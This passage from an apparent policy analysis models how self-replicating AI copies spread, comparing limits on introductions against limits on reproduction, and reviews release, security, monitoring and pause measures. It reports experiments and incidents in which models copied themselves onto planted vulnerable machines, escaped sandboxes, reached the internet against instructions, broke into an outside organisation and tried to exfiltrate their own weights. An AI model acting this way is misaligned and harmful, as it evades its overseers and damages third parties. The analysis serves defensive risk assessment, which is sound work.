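This has the same form as R/(1−R), with R replaced by R(1−s), the effective reproduction number of the cascades that die out. R(1−s) falls as R rises, so the leverage falls too, from 9.7 at R = 1.1 to 4.7 at 1.2 and 1.7 at 1.5. It reaches 1 at R of about 1.76, where R(1−s) is a half. Above that value, a small percentage cut in λ prevents more take-offs than the same percentage cut in R. At R = 3 the leverage is only 0.2, because 94 per cent of introductions take off and nearly all of them still would if R were slightly lower.

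Reproduction limits can still be useful when R is above 1.76, because that figure applies only to small cuts, and a large enough cut takes R below 1. At R = 2, for instance, halving λ prevents half of the take-offs. Halving R brings it to the critical point, which reduces the share of introductions that reach 1,000 copies from about 80 per cent to 2.5 per cent. For cuts of a half, introduction limits work better only when R exceeds about 2.7.

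Counting take-offs also becomes rather artificial above the critical point. After one cascade has spread through most of the available machines, it hardly matters whether there would have been 1,700 more that year or 800. What matters then is when the first one happens. If introductions arrive independently at a steady rate, the mean wait until the first introduction that takes off is

1 / (λs).

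Halving λ doubles the mean wait for the first take-off. With the smaller figure of 20 introductions a year, the wait goes from about 3.4 months to 6.8 at R = 1.1, and from 23 days to 46 at R = 2. With the running example's 10,000 introductions, it goes from 5 hours to 10 at R = 1.1. The delay is long only if take-offs are already rare, which requires a small λ or an R very close to 1. For a mean wait of ten years, λ could be no more than about one introduction every 21 months at R = 1.1, or one every eight years at R = 2. Even then, the first take-off has a 63 per cent chance of coming within ten years, because these waiting times vary widely.

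The formula overstates the benefit of introduction limits if λ is itself growing. Suppose introductions double every six months as more people obtain capable models. Halving them returns the rate to its level six months earlier, so the limit gives a delay of at most six months, however small λ is. Epidemiologists found the same effect in studies of travel during pandemics. Caley, Becker and Philp (2007), in *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, found that moderate reductions in travel would delay a local epidemic by only days or weeks. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* estimates that a 70 per cent fall in exported COVID-19 cases led to a delay of no more than about two days in Japan.

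Lowering R can also delay an epidemic, even if R stays above 1. Caley and colleagues divide the delay into the time until an epidemic starts and the time until it has gathered momentum, and a lower R extends both. Lowering R from 1.2 to 1.1 reduces the survival probability from 31 per cent to 18 per cent, which lengthens the mean wait for a take-off by almost 80 per cent. A thousandfold expansion then takes about 72 generations on average, up from 38. Lowering λ does not change the growth rate.

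If defenders can get R below 1 within a year, introduction limits that delay the first take-off by a year may prevent it altogether. If R stays at 2, the same limits only postpone it.

### Uneven copying

Everything so far assumes Poisson offspring, meaning that only luck makes some copies produce more copies than others. Real spread is often much less even. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, a 2005 paper in *Nature*, describes how an average such as R can hide large differences between individuals, as it did in the SARS outbreak, when certain people infected unusually many others.

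Epidemiologists usually describe such differences with the negative binomial distribution, which has mean R, dispersion parameter k and variance R(1 + R/k). A smaller k means more uneven spread, and a very large k gives approximately the Poisson distribution. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k at about 0.1, which suggests that roughly 10 per cent of infected people caused 80 per cent of further infections. With k = 0.1 and R = 0.90, about 79 per cent of AI copies would make no others, compared with 41 per cent under the Poisson distribution.

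Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith give the chance of each cascade size under this distribution. It depends on R through (R/k)^(j−1) / (1 + R/k)^(kj+j−1). Taking the logarithm, differentiating and multiplying by R, as before, gives

(j − 1) − R(kj + j − 1)/(k + R) = k/(k + R) · [(1 − R)j − 1].

The bracket is the same as in the Poisson case. Averaging over all sizes from n upwards, the leverage becomes

leverage of R = k/(k + R) · ((1 − R) · E[T | T ≥ n] − 1).

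At R = 0.90 and k = 0.1, the new factor is 0.1. The leverage falls sixfold, from 114 to 19, rather than tenfold, because uneven copying also increases the average size of a large cascade from 1,153 copies to about 1,880.

Cutting R has less leverage when copies spread through the badly guarded clusters described earlier. With Poisson offspring, a cascade of 1,000 copies needs 999 separate acts of copying, and a cut in R makes each one less likely. If a copy that finds a cluster makes ten others at once, about 100 finds are enough, so a 1 per cent cut in the chance of finding a cluster has far fewer opportunities to stop the cascade.

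The next table shows the leverage of R for n = 1,000, with N for 10,000 introductions a year in brackets. These values are also calculated from assumed inputs.

| R | Poisson | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 114 (0.1) | 66 (1.5) | 19 (15) |
| 0.95 | 72 (15) | 44 (29) | 15 (38) |
| 0.99 | 44 (166) | 30 (133) | 12 (67) |
| 1.00 | 39 (252) | 28 (178) | 12 (76) |

Reducing R keeps a large advantage over reducing introductions in every cell. But a policymaker at R = 0.90 who assumed Poisson offspring when k was 0.1 would underestimate the number of large cascades about 150-fold and overestimate the leverage of R sixfold. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that uneven spread produces more isolated cases and more large chains. This holds in the first two rows, but closer to the critical point uneven spread makes large cascades rarer, because more introductions stop immediately.

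Nobody has measured k for AI copies. For conventional computer worms, *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) uses a mathematical model and simulations to find that the number of machines each infected machine infects roughly follows a geometric distribution, which corresponds to k = 1. Half of the infected machines infect no others, and over 98 per cent infect five or fewer. The number of new copies each AI copy makes may well vary more, because the machines that can run them differ so much.

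The formula keeps k fixed while R falls, as if defenders made copying a little harder everywhere. A measure aimed at the few hosts that produce most of the copies would lower R and also make the number of copies per host less uneven. Well below the critical point, it would therefore prevent more large cascades than the table suggests.

Above the critical point, uneven copying makes take-offs much less likely. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives a survival chance of 24 per cent for a disease with R = 3 and k = 0.16. With Poisson offspring it would be 94 per cent. Because the survival chance is lower, a higher R can increase the number of take-offs by more. The value of R above which small cuts to introductions work better than small cuts to reproduction therefore rises from 1.76 with Poisson offspring to 2.0 for k = 1 and about 2.35 for k = 0.1.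 Uneven copying also delays the first take-off. With 20 introductions a year and R = 1.1, the mean wait is about three years at k = 0.1, compared with 3.4 months for Poisson offspring.

### Equal percentages, unequal costs

Leverage compares equal percentage cuts in λ and R, but there is no reason to think these cuts are equally hard to make. A developer can cut its own contribution to λ with one decision about who may use a model, whereas cutting R by 1 per cent could mean changing security practice on a very large number of other people's computers.

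At R = 0.95 with Poisson offspring, a 1 per cent cut in R lowers the count as much as a 53 per cent cut in λ, so limiting reproduction is the better choice unless that 1 per cent cut is harder to achieve than preventing about half of all introductions. If k is 0.1, the same cut in R matches only about a 14 per cent cut in λ, so limiting introductions becomes competitive once preventing about 14 per cent of them is as easy as the cut in R.

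Mummah and colleagues account for relative cost when comparing total cases, and they assume diminishing returns on spending. If a small budget can cut introductions by ten times the percentage it can cut transmission, then by their formula the R at which both strategies lower total cases equally rises from 0.5 to about 0.91.

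## Estimating introductions and reproduction from the evidence

Nobody has measured λ or R for AI copies outside a laboratory. The experiments of 2026 show how often a model sets up a copy when researchers pick a vulnerable target and tell it to try. The incidents of 2026 show agents going beyond what their developers allowed, which falls well short of starting an uncontrolled copy. On this evidence, R in the real world could be close to zero or well above 1. Because N is so sensitive to R, this uncertainty makes N harder to estimate than not knowing λ does.

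### What a success rate measures

R is the product of three quantities: how many machines a copy tries before it stops or somebody removes it, what share of those machines it could break into and run on, and how often it succeeds on such a machine. Laboratory tests mostly measure the third.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran more than 1,000 trials. In the main series, the target was a web application with one planted flaw, and a trial succeeded if the new instance answered queries at the end. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

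| Model | Weights | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | private | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | private | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | private | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | private | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | private | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 16 of 48 | 33% |

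Opus 4 gained administrator rights on the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and had a working model at the end of two. So nearly all of the improvement over the nine months to Opus 4.6 came from transferring and starting a model rather than from breaking in. The individual rates are rough because the samples are small. For example, 16 successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 47 per cent.

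The 81 per cent success rate for Opus 4.6 bears on λ rather than R, because Opus was installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and not itself. On a stranger's server, a successful installation would be an introduction. Any further copies would depend on the Qwen model, which succeeded 19 per cent of the time, so only the open-weight rows bear on R.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate was 19 per cent on the first hop, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The targets had different flaws at different hops, so the fall could come from harder targets instead of weaker copies. These rates also exclude refusals, which made up 62 per cent of runs on the first hop, none on the second and 78 per cent on the third. If refusals count as failures, the rates become 7, 9 and 1 per cent, and success no longer falls at every hop.

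Whether to count refusals depends on whether someone launched the copy deliberately or it escaped by accident. Someone who launches copies deliberately can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so the relevant rates are those that exclude refusals. In an accidental escape, a refusal is a real obstacle.

The other two quantities in R are much less certain. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes in these tests, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour for ten days and succeeds on a third of suitable machines. If every machine it tried resembled the test target, it would make 80 copies. R would be 1 if one machine in 80 resembled the target, and 0.08 if one in 1,000 did. Nobody knows the real share, and the experiment could not have measured it because the agent's instructions included the target's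 address. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable graphics processors.

Their targets also had no firewall or intrusion detection, and each stored login details in a place where real applications rarely keep them. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Such monitoring would reduce all three quantities, since it also shortens the time a copy has. Survival is probably the hardest to infer from short trials. In its earlier component tests, AISI found that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access.

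### Growth on a test network

The worm that Guan and colleagues built had to find its own way through a network, so their results come closer to R. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows machines and household or industrial devices, and the researchers had given every one a common flaw. On average the worm identified 31.3 of the flaws, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in some runs. (Guan and colleagues put the share of the network that the worm took over at 73.8 per cent. That is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws it identified. As a share of 33 machines it is 70 per cent.)

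A crude reproduction number follows from these averages. If every infected machine infected R others, then over five generations

R + R² + R³ + R⁴ + R⁵ = 20.4,

which gives an R of about 1.5. This is arithmetic on published averages, and it assumes that every generation grew by the same factor. In a network this small, growth was probably faster at first and slower later.

The figure doesn't transfer to a defended network, where fewer machines would have an open flaw and staff would disconnect some infected machines before they infected others. If those differences together removed more than a third of the worm's successes, R would fall below 1. Other differences would raise R. A real network can have thousands of machines, so the worm would not run out of easy targets after the first 20. Guan and colleagues also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and a criminal would add one.

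The 1.5 also counts every infected machine, including the weaker devices that held no copy of the model. In the formula for N, R is the number of further model-running machines that each model-running machine leads to, and the total of 20.4 doesn't separate these from the weaker devices.

### Household devices and a forecast of days

If copies could run on cheap devices, many more machines would be suitable hosts. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments on this possibility by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The team also ran a larger model split across 15 television boxes, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't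 need data centers*. At that speed, a 1,000-token response takes about 43 minutes.

In a separate test of spreading, the team set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, planted a worm on one and instructed it to reach the others, which it could enter without a password. The worm relied on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, for its reasoning. The model ran on a separate server because the eight machines could not hold it. The worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

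On each machine, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2 therefore never copied itself, and that no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Because the copied model could not have done the work itself, switching off the separate server would have stopped the spread. The test shows that a strong model can organise the steps, but it gives no value for R.

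*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports several objections to the test from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers told the programs to spread and deliberately left the machines open. Leaving the machines open is the most serious problem for an estimate of R, because it sets the share of vulnerable machines to 100 per cent. The instruction to spread matters less. It makes the test a poor guide to accidental escapes, but anyone launching a worm on purpose would give the same instruction.

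Kurtzer's complaint about the launching software applies less to the Palisade work. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine. The model then copied itself to three more machines in a chain across three continents, with each instance starting the next. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after the third hop. However, they had planted the flaws, and one successful chain is not enough to estimate a success rate. They also ran a self-driven version repeatedly in the laboratory with the larger Qwen model, which produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

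Bailey objects that a model split across many boxes is not self-replicating like a worm. This applies to the television boxes, not to the eight-machine test. Martin's suspicion of vendor exaggeration applies most strongly to the timescale. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. Even if the projection is right, the tests use machines without passwords, so success on them would not establish that R exceeds 1 on real home networks. The researchers acknowledge part of this, writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" in a passage that NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes.

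Zhou and Freeman also expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. A population can only keep doubling if R is above 1, so this describes how fast a successful replicator might grow and not whether one would succeed. It doesn't determine R either. If each copy makes its successors after g days and the population doubles every d days, then

R = 2^(g/d).

With a doubling time of three days, R is about 1.26 if a generation takes one day and about 10 if it takes ten days. Removing a quarter of the copies before they spread would end growth in the first case but barely slow it in the second. Guan and colleagues' worm doubled about every 1.6 days on average over its week, but R can't be estimated from that without the length of a generation.

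The branching model assumes that R is the same in every generation, which may not hold if copies learn from their predecessors. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a model on a device rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent later. With such learning, a cascade could begin below the critical point and cross it later, and an estimate of R from short cascades would miss this.

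### Incidents as a guide to λ

The public evidence on λ consists mostly of cases in which an agent did something nobody had authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during an evaluation and gained access to a real organisation's systems. After finding a fourth, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

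This count is unusual in having a denominator, which gives a rate of about one incident per 120 million transcripts. But the rate means very little. The search deliberately covered many kinds of transcript, including evaluations unrelated to hacking. All four incidents happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. If a single set-up mistake caused them all, they are closer to one event than to four. Four independent events are compatible with an expected number of about 1 to 10 in a similar period, and one event with 0.03 to 5.6.

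More importantly, none of these incidents was an introduction, nor was the break-in at Hugging Face. During the break-in, the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, as Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* explains, and the agents did not copy them or try to get computing power elsewhere.

To get from incidents to λ, an analyst would have to multiply by the chance that an escaped agent goes on to set up a copy. The available figures for that chance vary so much with the situation that an analyst could defend almost any multiplier from zero to a half by choosing the experiment. According to Air and colleagues, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of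 trials after training on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent without those documents. In another study they cite, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure.

The incident counts could also be far below λ, because they cover only breakouts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and launches it as a worm leaves nothing in any developer's transcripts. *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI* observes that most tools in history have multiplied because people chose to multiply them. An AI model could spread the same way.

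It therefore makes sense to estimate thefts, breakouts and deliberate launches separately and add them up. Incident reports help mainly with breakouts, and they show only how often the first of several steps happens. For deliberate launches, the number of people with both the skill and the motive probably matters more than anything in an AI company's records.

### Estimating R from finished cascades

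If investigators ever have records of real cascades, they can estimate R without observing a single act of copying. Suppose they know of 20 introductions that led to 200 copies in total, counting the first ones, and all the cascades have ended. The other 180 copies must each have come from one of the 200. Each copy therefore made 0.9 others on average. In general,

R ≈ 1 − (introductions / total copies).

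De Serres, Gay and Farrington proposed this estimator in *Epidemiology of Transmissible Diseases after Elimination* (2000) for diseases such as measles where travellers keep bringing in new cases. Investigators only have to decide whether each copy was an introduction. They don't need to know which copy made which, or when.

A single finished tree, like the eight-copy one, is no use for estimating R. The estimator works for many introductions if R is below 1 and investigators include every cascade, however small. If they include only finished cascades, the duality principle implies that a true R of 1.1 would appear as about 0.91.

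Guan and colleagues' runs show how wrong the estimator can be when its conditions don't hold. Fifteen starting machines led to about 321 infected machines, including the original 15, so the formula gives 0.95. The crude growth calculation gave 1.5 for the same runs. The formula's result is below 1 because the time limit and the size of the network cut every run short, not because the worm was dying out.

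Chance is a large source of error even with perfect records. With Poisson offspring and m introductions, the standard error of the estimate is about

√(R(1 − R)/m).

For 20 introductions and an R of 0.90, the standard error is 0.067, which gives a 95 per cent range for R from about 0.77 to 1.03. In the running example, N is practically zero at the bottom of that range and several hundred a year at the top. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 225 introductions. If copying is as uneven as in the earlier case with k = 0.1, the standard error is about three times larger, and a small sample will often contain none of the rare copies that produce most of the new ones.

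Undetected cascades cause a different error, which more data won't fix. Suppose R is 0.90, and 100 introductions lead to 1,000 copies. About 41 of the introductions stop at a single copy. If nobody notices those, investigators find 59 cascades containing 959 copies and estimate R as 1 − 59/959, or 0.94. They underestimate λ by 41 per cent and overestimate R by only 4 per cent, but the error in R matters far more. At the scale of the running example, these errors would lead them to expect about three large cascades a year when the true figure is 0.1.

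Missing the links between copies has the opposite effect. If investigators find all 1,000 copies but can't trace 90 of them to a parent, they may record those 90 as new introductions. They would then count 190 introductions and estimate R as 0.81. N would appear to be almost zero, and introduction limits would look more useful than they are. Investigators could easily make this mistake with AI copies, because a copy that downloads its weights from a public library leaves no file transfers that link it to its parent. Cascades that are still growing also lower the estimate of R, because they are recorded before they reach their final size.

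### What a quiet record proves

An analyst who has observed no large cascades can still put an upper limit on their probability. If each introduction has a chance p of becoming a large cascade, the chance that none of m introductions does is (1 − p)^m. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after m introductions without a large cascade, p is below about 3/m with 95 per cent confidence.

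Twenty such introductions would give a weak limit of 15 per cent. With Poisson offspring, that would still allow an R of up to about 1.08. If copying were as uneven as k = 0.1, R could be as high as about 2.5, because most introductions then die out even when R is high. Ruling out R = 1 with Poisson offspring would take about 120 introductions. Confirming the running example's chance of 1 in 100,000 at R = 0.90 would take 300,000.

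The limit on N is simpler. If m introductions happened over t years, λ is about m/t, and multiplying by 3/m gives

N < 3/t.

The number of introductions cancels out. One year without a large cascade shows only that N is probably below 3 a year, and ten such years would show that it is probably below 0.3. This is useful because nobody has a list of introductions, but somebody would probably notice a cascade of 1,000 copies.

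But the calculation assumes that conditions stayed the same throughout the period, and they didn't. In the Palisade tests, Opus 4 had a success rate of 6 per cent, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, had a success rate of 81 per cent. An analyst can therefore infer very little about 2027 from a quiet 2024. Only the most recent months are relevant, and over six months the limit on N is 6 a year.

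### When R is uncertain

When R is uncertain, putting a single best guess into the formula can make N far too low. Suppose R is equally likely to be 0.85 or 1.00, so its mean is 0.925. An introduction almost never produces a cascade of 1,000 copies at 0.85, but 2.52 per cent of introductions do at 1.00. The overall chance is half of that, or 1.26 per cent, which is about 75 times the chance at 0.925.

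The table gives N for 10,000 introductions a year, with Poisson-distributed offspring numbers. The mean of R is 0.925 in every row. The values are again calculated from assumed inputs.

| What the analyst believes about R | N, large cascades per year |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.925 | 1.7 |
| Equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.95 | 8 |
| Equally likely to be 0.85 or 1.00 | 126 |

The expected count of 126 in the last row is the average of a world with practically no large cascades and a world with about 252, so a typical year in either world would have a count far from 126. An analyst who reports only the average hides this.

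Uncertainty about λ doesn't have this effect if λ and R are unrelated. If λ is equally likely to be 5,000 or 15,000, the average N is the same as it would be at 10,000. But the release of a more capable open-weight model could raise both λ and R, in which case multiplying their separate averages would again understate N.

Using the mean of R also distorts the comparison between strategies. At the mean of 0.925, a 1 per cent cut in R lowers N by about 60 per cent. But if R is equally likely to be 0.85 or 1.00, nearly all the large cascades come from the 1.00 case, where the same cut lowers N by 34 per cent. Reproduction limits still have a large advantage per percentage point, but using the mean overstates that advantage and makes the problem look 75 times smaller.

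## Limiting introductions through release and access

A company that restricts its own models can lower λ only by the share of introductions that those models cause. Anyone can still download an open-weight model and launch it, so even a perfect restriction on private models leaves part of the expected count N. That part grows as open-weight models catch up with private ones. Restrictions help most if copies of private models would spread better than copies of open ones. This is possible, but nobody has measured it.

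### The parts of λ

A first copy can get loose because somebody steals it, because it breaks out of its developer's systems or because somebody launches it on purpose. For each route, the expected number of introductions is

number exposed × time exposed × chance of an introduction per unit of exposure,

and λ is the sum over all the routes. For theft, the number exposed is the number of places that store the weights. For breakouts it is the number of running instances, and for deliberate launches it is the number of people who can use the model or hold its weights.

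The figures below are invented. They add up to 20 introductions a year, the smaller of the two values of λ in the earlier examples. The time exposed is one year in every row.

| Route | Number exposed | Introductions per year for each | Introductions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of private weights | 5 storage sites | 0.4 | 2 |
| Breakout from a developer's systems | 50,000 running agents | 0.00004 | 2 |
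| Deliberate launch through an account | 1,000,000 users | 0.000004 | 4 |
| Launch or escape from open weights | 300,000 holders | 0.00004 | 12 |

The 0.4 for theft is a one in ten chance of a theft at each site multiplied by an average of four launches per theft. The copies in the account row are of an open-weight model, because the user's agent cannot access the private weights.

Halving any factor halves the introductions in its own row but doesn't change the other rows. Stopping every breakout would therefore lower both λ and N by only 10 per cent.

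### Withholding a model or releasing it in stages

Withholding a model cuts outside users to zero, and releasing it in stages keeps their number small at first. In the example, admitting a tenth of the users for the whole year would cut introductions in the account row from 4 to 0.4, if the users admitted were typical. A developer can limit access in these ways without anyone else's cooperation. It can also reverse the release of a hosted model, which runs on computers it controls, by closing the service.

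Staged release gives the developer a chance to see trouble early, but a trial with no introductions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 10,000 people use a model for a month and none of them starts a copy, the 3/m limit from earlier puts the chance of an introduction below 3 in 10,000 per user per month. At that limit, a million users could still cause up to 300 introductions a month. A trial of this size can reveal only very common problems, and only if somebody would notice an introduction.

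Withholding a model from the public also doesn't limit the instances running inside the company. OpenAI disclosed two incidents in July 2026, and both involved internal models the public never had access to, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, a model got onto the internet and published its benchmark results, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept looking for a way around them, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, fixed the weaknesses and then resumed use on a limited scale. Researchers also often test versions without the safeguards of the public release, so some of the least restrained instances run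 inside the developer's systems.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview has the same weakness. In what Air and colleagues call the Mythos incident, a model found and exploited real vulnerabilities by itself and, though it transferred no weights, escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software. Limiting access to a short list of outside users reduces how many people could misuse such a model, but it does not change the chance that a given running instance escapes.

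In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets with little human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the resulting controls, which include isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and encryption of the weights. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet them. Isolation and tool limits also make breakouts less likely, and encryption makes theft harder, though replication was not OpenAI's stated reason for the controls.

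### Identity checks and access tiers

Identity checks target the few users who would start a copy on purpose. Suppose all 4 launches through accounts in the example come from 1,000 of the million users. A check that stops 750 of them reduces the launches from 4 to 1, and the only other people it turns away are those it flags by mistake. A waiting list that shuts out half of all users at random reduces the launches only to 2.

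Developers can also let some users do more than others. Anthropic (2026) describes plans, dating from October 2024, for standard safeguards for general users and looser ones for partners who pass a review of their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the trustworthiness of a model's users can be part of the argument that deploying it is safe.

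Investigators might discover a failed check by tracing a copy back to an approved account. The failure might also go unnoticed, since an agent preparing to spread can look much like one doing legitimate security testing. A person whom the developer refuses can also turn to an open-weight model. If half of the account launches moved to open weights, blocking all 4 would lower λ by only 2.

### Protecting the weights

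Better security at each site and fewer sites storing the weights both make theft less likely. The research organisation RAND grades this kind of protection in security levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate large-scale research. At that level, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

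RAND's SL5 standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's judgement that this is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. So a developer can make theft much harder, but no company can yet promise to keep out a determined major state.

Thieves copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft until its model turns up on somebody else's computer. By then the thief could have launched it several times. Anthropic's 2024 plans included planting fake weights to reveal intruders, requiring several people to authorise access to the real weights, and making that access temporary.

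These plans belong to ASL-3, the protections Anthropic introduced for its stronger models in May 2025. That month Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It reasoned that the weapons risk comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from users bypassing its safeguards than from theft. A few employees who might steal the weights would therefore add little to this risk. This reasoning does not apply to replication, because one employee who takes the weights can launch as many copies as the available machines allow.

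### Launch caps and pauses

In the formula for λ, a launch cap reduces the number of agents exposed, and a pause reduces the time they are exposed. Halving the number of agents with internet tools halves the expected breakouts if each agent has its own independent chance of escaping. A cap helps much less if the agents share a flawed environment and can tell each other about the flaw. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that models cooperated on obscure web message boards in earlier incidents. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw, at least one of 1,000 agents is practically certain to find it. The chance is still above 99 per cent with 500 agents and about 10 per cent with 10. In that case, repairing the environment is far better than halving the number of agents.

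In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling the models in the Hugging Face break-in "rogue", since they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. She also says that few people understand the limits of sandboxes. If she is right, the factor to reduce is the chance of escape per agent, which depends on the quality of the sandbox and on how the developer sets the task.

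OpenAI first responded to the break-in by stopping all frontier-model work in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then restored a more limited way of running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

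A second halt followed in September. On the 20th, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Eleven days is 3 per cent of a year, so a pause of that length would by itself reduce the example's 2 breakouts a year by only about 0.06.

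OpenAI's later changes matter more. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Before adopting this policy, it had groups of agents try to escape from their test environments, and they exposed a series of weaknesses. OpenAI said the policy was meant to stop models in training from reaching outside systems. It also lowers the chance of an introduction in each hour of training, for as long as the policy lasts.

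Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, staff can let it use more of the internet, the Slack messaging service and the company's code and infrastructure than it could during training. At that stage, the company relies more on alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) and on live monitoring.

Monitoring shortens the time between an escape and a shutdown. In the September incident, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Air and colleagues ran a chain of three replications across three continents, which took about 54 minutes each on average. A response as fast as September's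 could therefore interrupt a replication before it finished.

OpenAI's general standard allows more time. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If responders can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. An hour could be enough for a copy to start on somebody else's machine, where OpenAI could not stop it. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replicating agent might have taken its next step sooner.

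A breakout that the monitors miss might still appear in the agents' transcripts, unless the agents have altered them. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can edit them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployed models.

These measures take time and money. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom InfoCom cites, argued that disconnecting whole data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the security gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

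### What a restriction leaves

Let φ be the share of introductions that comes from models outside a restriction. If every introduction has the same chance of becoming a large cascade, a perfect restriction multiplies N by φ. In the example, 12 of the 20 introductions come from open weights, so φ is 0.6. Perfect control of private models and their users would therefore lower N by 40 per cent. A restriction that stopped only 80 per cent of the other 8 introductions would lower N by 32 per cent. At R = 0.95 with Poisson offspring, cutting R by about 0.7 per cent would lower N by as much as the perfect restriction.

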